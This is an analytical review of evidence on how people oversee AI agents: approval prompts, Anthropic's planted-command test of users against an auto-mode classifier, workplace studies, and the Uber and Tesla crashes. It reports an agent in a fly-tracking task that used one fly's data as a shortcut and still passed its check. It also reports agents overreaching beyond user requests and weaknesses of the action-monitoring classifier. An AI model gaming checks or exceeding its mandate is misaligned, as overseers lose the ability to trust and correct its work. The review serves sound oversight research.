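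The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion. If 1 prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else, approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. Their answers would differ on only 10 of 10,000 prompts.

An approval rate of 97% is compatible with almost any level of care. In this example, it means refusing 300 of 10,000 prompts, ten of which are for dangerous commands. One user might refuse all ten dangerous commands, plus 290 harmless ones because there was a better way to do the job. Another might refuse 300 prompts at random and, on average, approve 9.7 of the ten dangerous commands.

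The comparison with plans has a similar problem. Sending a plan back is a normal way to ask for changes, so users may reject plans more often because plans need changing more often. Still, the 39% shows that users will say no to an agent when they understand what it proposes and have an opinion about it.

Anthropic's earlier post reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. These figures don't show whether users became less careful or the agent made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

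Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts burdensome. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed nearly any command. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already switched off.

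Loosening an approval setting is a deliberate choice, unlike a careless click. It can be sensible on a computer that holds nothing valuable, but it can also lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). People who lose nothing don't file reports, so these numbers don't measure how risky the settings are. But they suggest that many of these users didn't approve a prompt carelessly, because they never saw one.

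OpenAI has described the same habits but has not published a comparable approval rate. In an account of its automated reviewer, it says that some users switch to a mode with no enforced limits and others approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Users who want fewer prompts may have no good alternative. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that often the only other option was an automated reviewer over which users had little or no control.

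### A test with one dangerous command

Measuring how many dangerous commands people miss requires a seeded-error test, in which researchers plant a dangerous command and record who catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval did no damage.

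Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
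|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much human review would add to auto mode. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught 6 of them, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

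Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue here, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If testers who rushed were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop would come from their rushing rather than from fatigue.

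The 5% refusal rate after 50 prompts is also close to the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse for any reason. The two groups of people are different, but by that point refusals may have had very little to do with danger.

Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. Someone who has seen fifty harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. In an experiment described below, people spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, a user would need more than two hours to read 1,000 prompts and find the one dangerous command in the earlier example. That might be worth the time if the command would erase a company's database, but the user can't know what the command would do without reading it.

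The test has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have approved a command they would have refused at work. Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In the same announcement, it reported that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers delivered about 25% more code changes.

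The study also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The same version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate.

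If the 0.4% and 89% rates both applied to 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, auto mode would block about four safe actions and usually the dangerous one, so roughly four in five blocks would be false alarms. That many false alarms is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the job, but a person who got mostly false alarms would have one more reason to stop reading them.

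Because of these limits, 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a programmer would catch in her own project. But more careful testers would have had to catch over six times as many dangerous commands to reach 89%.

### People do better with fewer and clearer prompts

An independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people wrongly approve or wrongly refuse an agent's actions. Participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day included 11 actions that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones.

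That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, and the design probably explains much of the difference. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. There were only 18 prompts, and participants should have refused more than a third of them. They also had no other task, whereas Anthropic's testers were supposed to be coding.

Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Twelve approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend.

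In a second group, an AI model screened the actions first and sent ten of them to the user, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group could write rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when prompted, approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Automated checks and written rules that ask the user to decide still depend on how carefully the user answers.

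Programmers describe their own habits more favourably than the test results suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The researchers recruited these volunteers through contacts and social media.

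A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reading every request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrative access. If these answers are accurate, programmers pay less attention to requests that look routine, so they could miss the danger in a command like the one to run setup.py.

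### From user approval to an automated check

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and developers who paid for direct access to its models still had to turn it on themselves, but Anthropic planned to make it their default later. Users who had set a different default could keep it.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks any that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode also ignores the broadest allow-rules, such as one that allows any command starting with "python", so the classifier still checks those commands.

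According to Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible argument might lead it to approve something harmful. (Claude's arguments strongly influenced the analysts in Anthropic's trial.) When the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

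Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted-command test. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also don't measure how often sessions of each kind get flagged.

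Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. This advice is hard to reconcile with a test in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes more sense if people who review a few important actions do much better than people who answer prompts all day. The decline from 17% to 5% is some evidence that they do, but even the early testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. The earlier post said that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and the test suggests that few people do.

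On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. The supporting data came only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well people or the classifier handle actions outside programming. The change also means that the typical user decides whether to leave auto mode on instead of approving individual actions, which affects what that user can fairly be blamed for.

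### Does experience make people careless?

Many users had moved away from approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

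Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This change alone would cause some increase in interruptions, because users who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt and have less need to stop the agent midway.

A rough calculation suggests that the growing share of automatic sessions doesn't fully explain why experienced users interrupt more often. If only that share changed, rising from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in the others for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%. This assumes that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns. That difference in interruption rates seems too large. Experienced users therefore probably also interrupt more often within each kind of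 session, either because they notice trouble sooner or because they give the agent longer and harder tasks.

The interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions people catch. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let the agent carry on in more than 90% of turns. Many of those turns presumably needed no intervention, but without planted errors nobody can tell how many did need it.

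Some evidence suggests that inattention does not fully explain why some people delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five per instruction from a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verifiable success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

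These ratings measure knowledge of the task, not practice with Claude Code, so the experts are not necessarily the experienced users of the February study. The ratings are also partly circular, because they depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Even so, a user who knows what the result should look like can let an agent work for longer and still recognise a mistake.

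Letting the agent run is probably the better strategy when mistakes develop slowly or the user can undo them. Salerno's survey suggests that programmers who do this also check the work later, since 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents and 52.3% said they review the result afterwards. The strategy works badly when a command destroys something in under a second. In a separate sample of actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a user could supervise well this way for months and still lose a database. To measure that risk, researchers would have to plant a harmful action in a running session and see whether the user stops it in time. Anthropic's August test planted commands only in prompts.

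### What chat records show

Chat records contain fewer signs of whether anyone checked the AI's answers, because users rarely have to approve anything and usually act on the answers somewhere else. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users refined or built on earlier answers in 85.7% of 9,830 Claude conversations from January 2026, questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%.

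Users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that polished output may discourage questions, but it also notes that users may have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague. The overall rate of 8.7% is best read as a minimum, since people can look up a fact without mentioning it in the chat.

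Users sometimes return to a chat and report what happened when they followed the AI's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study of 1.5 million conversations, looked for distorted beliefs and for cases in which Claude might lead people to act against their own values. It found severe potential for the second in about 1 in 6,000 conversations. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted came back with regrets such as "I should have listened to my intuition". Anthropic stresses that people asked for these messages and usually accepted them "with minimal pushback". But the researchers selected these conversations for their potential to do harm, so we can't infer from them how often people accept ordinary advice unchecked.

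Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic could not tell whether people were relying on Claude more or whether different people were leaving ratings.

Outside researchers have begun to study the same kind of records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups chose their own questions about Claude usage. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise control what they published. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and they received only the totals, without seeing the conversations themselves.

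Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used this arrangement to study 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. Of those they could assess, 56% involved consequential work, meaning work that affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high costs. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. Users accepted Claude's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks and in 13% of those with the highest stakes. This suggests that people become more careful when more depends on the answer, as Salerno's programmers said they did.

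These results depend heavily on Claude's classifications, which the researchers could check only in limited ways. For each question, they compared Claude's answers with their own on ten public conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until all ten matched. Because they used the same conversations to revise the wording, this agreement doesn't show that the questions would work as well on new conversations.

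People can also change an answer without checking it. A lawyer who rewrites every paragraph of an AI's draft but leaves in a citation to a nonexistent case would count as having adapted the output.

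## Studies of people overseeing AI at work

Researchers watch people work, interview them and design tools with them to learn how much time users had, what they could see and whether their employer wanted them to look for faults. Product logs leave these things out. The groups are small, and the researchers rarely count the errors that get through. But their studies can explain why someone who read an AI's work carefully still had little chance of seeing what was wrong with it.

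### A correct answer reached the wrong way

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary lab work using methods scientists would accept. They gave the agents tasks, then examined the results and the records of how the agents produced them.

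One task used videos of fruit flies moving around while a small light went on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer, and it passed.

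The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut would have given a wrong answer for a less typical fly. Unlike this laboratory, scientists who use an agent to analyse new data usually have no answer to compare with the agent's.

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (foot in the air). Ryo first checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. But the task also combined data from different files and programming environments. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one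 frame. The code still runs, and the legs in Ryo's plot still alternate. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to know about the two numbering systems and think to compare them.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge: understanding what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- Observation: being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
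- Control: being able to limit its tools, data and permissions, and to rule out certain actions.
- Intervention: stepping in to pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say the makers of the agents they observed concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Sterz and colleagues' epistemic condition for overseers covers both knowledge and observation, but it helps to separate them. Ryo, for example, knew exactly how to do the fly analysis but still needed the records to see that the agent had done something else.

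### Oversight before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh also distinguish between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it in real time and auditing its work afterwards, all of which are harder than they seem.

Auditing the work of AI agents can require a lot of reading. In an experiment that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents had to name the two cities farthest apart from west to east where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read to check a one-line answer. Asking an agent to explain its work is quicker, but the explanation may be wrong or incomplete.

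Monitoring involves much of the same information, but the overseer has to interpret it while the agent is still acting. Steering avoids this time pressure because the overseer does the work at the start. In the laboratory, the team argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt contained little more than the goal, the data and the desired output, while a full one added intermediate steps and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a full prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Ordinary users face a similar choice between spelling out every step, which saves them little work, and letting the agent choose the steps itself.

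Professional developers seem to steer and audit AI agents much more than they monitor them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience. They put effort into planning with the agent and reviewing its code, but rarely watched it run. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly. When an agent went wrong partway through a task, one developer found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

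Reviewing was difficult because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change the font size. Asking the agent to fix a fault also meant reviewing the code again, because the agent might have altered other parts. The developers therefore took shortcuts. They judged the work by the agent's plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent when it used tools they didn't know.

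These shortcuts save time and often work, but each has a weakness. An agent may depart from its plan. Tests catch only the faults they were written to detect, as when the fly analysis passed its test. One developer ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The review would appear complete in the company's records, but in Passi and Singh's terms, the developer had observation without knowledge.

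### Time, authority and incentives

The same interviews suggest that people review more carefully when colleagues will hold them to account. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system because other people would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". Developers also had different amounts of authority over their agents. One used an agent from another team, which had probably also chosen the underlying model.

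*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examined what people do when nobody explains how to oversee an AI. The researchers ran workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience of marking students' work. Participants were told that university rules required a human overseer. Each had 20 minutes to check an OpenAI model's marks on 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

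Most participants started by re-marking everything themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found frustrating and inefficient. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but fell back into old marking habits because the pages looked like an ordinary exam. The groups did not propose checking just a selection of answers until they had reflected on the task. Their suggestions included answers with full marks or none, and answers from students who had narrowly failed.

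Participants felt differently about the work depending on which errors they looked for. One looked for marks that the AI had given too generously and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more meaningful. If most overseers prefer the second task, they will correct harsh marks and leave generous ones alone. Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for the final marks, which the instructions had left unclear. Several groups later designed screens that sorted the answers by importance, and two of them left out an "accept" button for each answer because it would have encouraged people to mark everything again.

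In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas and several of the same researchers then followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors had to comment each week on at least five of the conversations that 159 statistics students had with an AI learning assistant. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the term, so the tutors skipped most of them.

The tutors could manage the workload but found the task repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had some reason to doubt it, since the researchers used the tutors' comments to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. Passi and Singh would call this a lack of control, because the tutors could report a fault but had no say in whether anyone fixed it.

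The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what counted as a fault. One tutor noticed having criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. The researchers concluded that a better screen could display a standard but not create one. The teaching team, or whoever else runs the system, has to decide how the assistant should behave, and until it does, nobody can fairly say that a tutor missed an error of that kind.

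In the ninth week the researchers also changed the tutors' screens. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. Nearly all reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The study measured how the work felt but did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes.

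Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or contest its output, and that they count oversight as part of people's workload. This advice is sensible, but their laboratory provides little direct evidence for it. The team there had time, expertise and full authority over the agents, because evaluating them was its job. The tutors and graders are better evidence of what happens when overseers lack these.

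*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, adds that employers should remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve. A hospital or a bank could appoint overseers with no such stake, but most people who use a coding agent can't, because they approve its actions themselves and want the job finished.

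### Do people lose the skills that oversight needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that supervisors tire and lose practice, and that beginners may never learn the underlying work. In their view, current products make this worse because companies design them around what the agent can do rather than what a person needs to supervise it.

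The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more output like that. The paper supports this with evidence that people prefer chatbots that flatter them, but it presents the full loop as a risk, not an observed effect.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. According to the paper, a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it works. The objection still has some force because experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often, which may be a sign that they have adapted.

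Tiredness is a different problem from loss of skill, because a break may restore someone's attention, but a person who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice without the AI. The drop in refusals over a session in Anthropic's planted-command test is therefore not evidence of lost skill. Mitchell and her co-authors also cite evidence that people writing essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but this may only mean they were doing less of the work at the time.

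*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of a North American hospital system that introduced an AI system to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The researchers studied 42 oncologists, physicists, other planning staff and administrators through interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud while working. Planning became about 15% faster, and staff said they felt more confident, but after a few months some began to worry. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

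Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the AI eroded clinicians' expertise while the hospital's usual measures showed improvement. They relied on what clinicians said and did in these sessions, and did not test how well clinicians could plan treatment without the AI before and after using it. Clinicians who approved plans too quickly may have become complacent without losing any skill. But experienced clinicians are well placed to notice a change in their own work, and a hospital that tracked only speed and plan quality would have missed it.

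Colonoscopy provides a more direct test, because doctors perform the same examination with and without AI. The AI marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

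*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, and there was no comparison group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason.

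A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

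| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Three of the six experienced doctors improved between the first and last phases, and the other three got worse.

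The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was helping, a habit that might carry over to the next patient. The Polish result may also have been a false alarm. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team also cites, detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have been improving anyway over such a long period.

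The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect.

There is even less evidence about beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of doctors who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better. This contradicts the fear that beginners who train with AI will never learn, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily account for the difference.

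The colonoscopy evidence makes a short-term drop plausible but gives little support to the idea of lasting damage. The studies measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which helps them notice growths the AI has missed, but didn't test whether doctors became worse at rejecting its false alarms, which an overseer also needs to do. The claim that supervising agents erodes the ability to supervise them remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to follow people for months and plant errors in the agents' work at the beginning and the end.

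### How far the workplace findings reach

The workplace studies cover a handful of sites and mostly unusual people. The 17 developers were heavy AI users at well-funded companies. The researchers chose them partly because less experienced people would probably find oversight harder, a reasonable guess that interviews with experts can't confirm. The developers described small tasks in mid-2025, and longer tasks may require more monitoring. The biologists were evaluating agents, not relying on them for their own research, and the graders spent 20 minutes on a job they had never done before.

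The findings also depend on how researchers interpret what they see and hear. In the team that interviewed the developers, one researcher first saw the shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as a way of coping. They settled on calling the shortcuts imperfect but necessary. Another team could have read the same transcripts differently, and the choice of interpretation matters a great deal when assigning blame.

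The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Samir Passi is an author of the Data & Society report, the developer interviews, the radiation oncology study and the position paper. Cedric Faas led both the grading workshops and the tutoring study, and used the framework from the first to analyse the second. These works may agree partly because the same people decided what to look for.

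None of these studies can show how common a problem is. Seventeen interviews can establish that an experienced developer sometimes approves code in a language they barely know, but not whether one in ten developers does this or nine in ten, or how many faults reach customers as a result.

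## Accidents and court cases in which a person failed to intervene

Researchers can learn from interviews why overseers miss errors, but interviews rarely cover what happened to the people those errors hurt. Accident investigators and courts start from the harm and have to decide what one particular person could have done, often with recordings and sworn testimony as evidence.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

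On the night of March 18, 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. Uber paid her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel, and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, combined the car's sensor data with video of Vasquez. This timeline draws on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

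| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving itself at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, which puts Herzberg in an attentive driver's normal view | Looking down |
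| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. It also intended the delay to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The alert came about 1.8 seconds too late for full braking to stop the car before it hit Herzberg.

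The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez had streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said instead that she was reading work messages on one phone while the show played on another. The camera recorded where she was looking, but the phone was out of its view.

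Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But in the emergency she would have had to notice the danger herself, so her failure was an omission error.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised several decisions that Uber had made before Vasquez started her shift:

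- Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier, which allowed it to run more cars.
- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In simulations by Volvo, which assumed perfect sensors, those brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
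- It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained nine.

Uber also trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its software was not designed to account for them. The company had therefore foreseen the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it.

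Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although the NTSB had spread its criticism much more evenly. The chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, Polk, reviewed the case because Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019) but gave no reasons, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

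At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Both points are consistent with the NTSB's findings. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits the criminal outcome, since only the operator faced charges, but it fits Vasquez's conduct less well because she could control her phone use, even though she had no control over the software or the staffing.

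### Autopilot and drivers who looked away

Vasquez was a trained employee in an experimental car, whereas Tesla sold Autopilot to the public. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489, mostly because another driver was at fault, the data were inadequate or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

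NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. It would have been visible for less than two seconds in only eight. Most of these drivers had at least as much time as Vasquez. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

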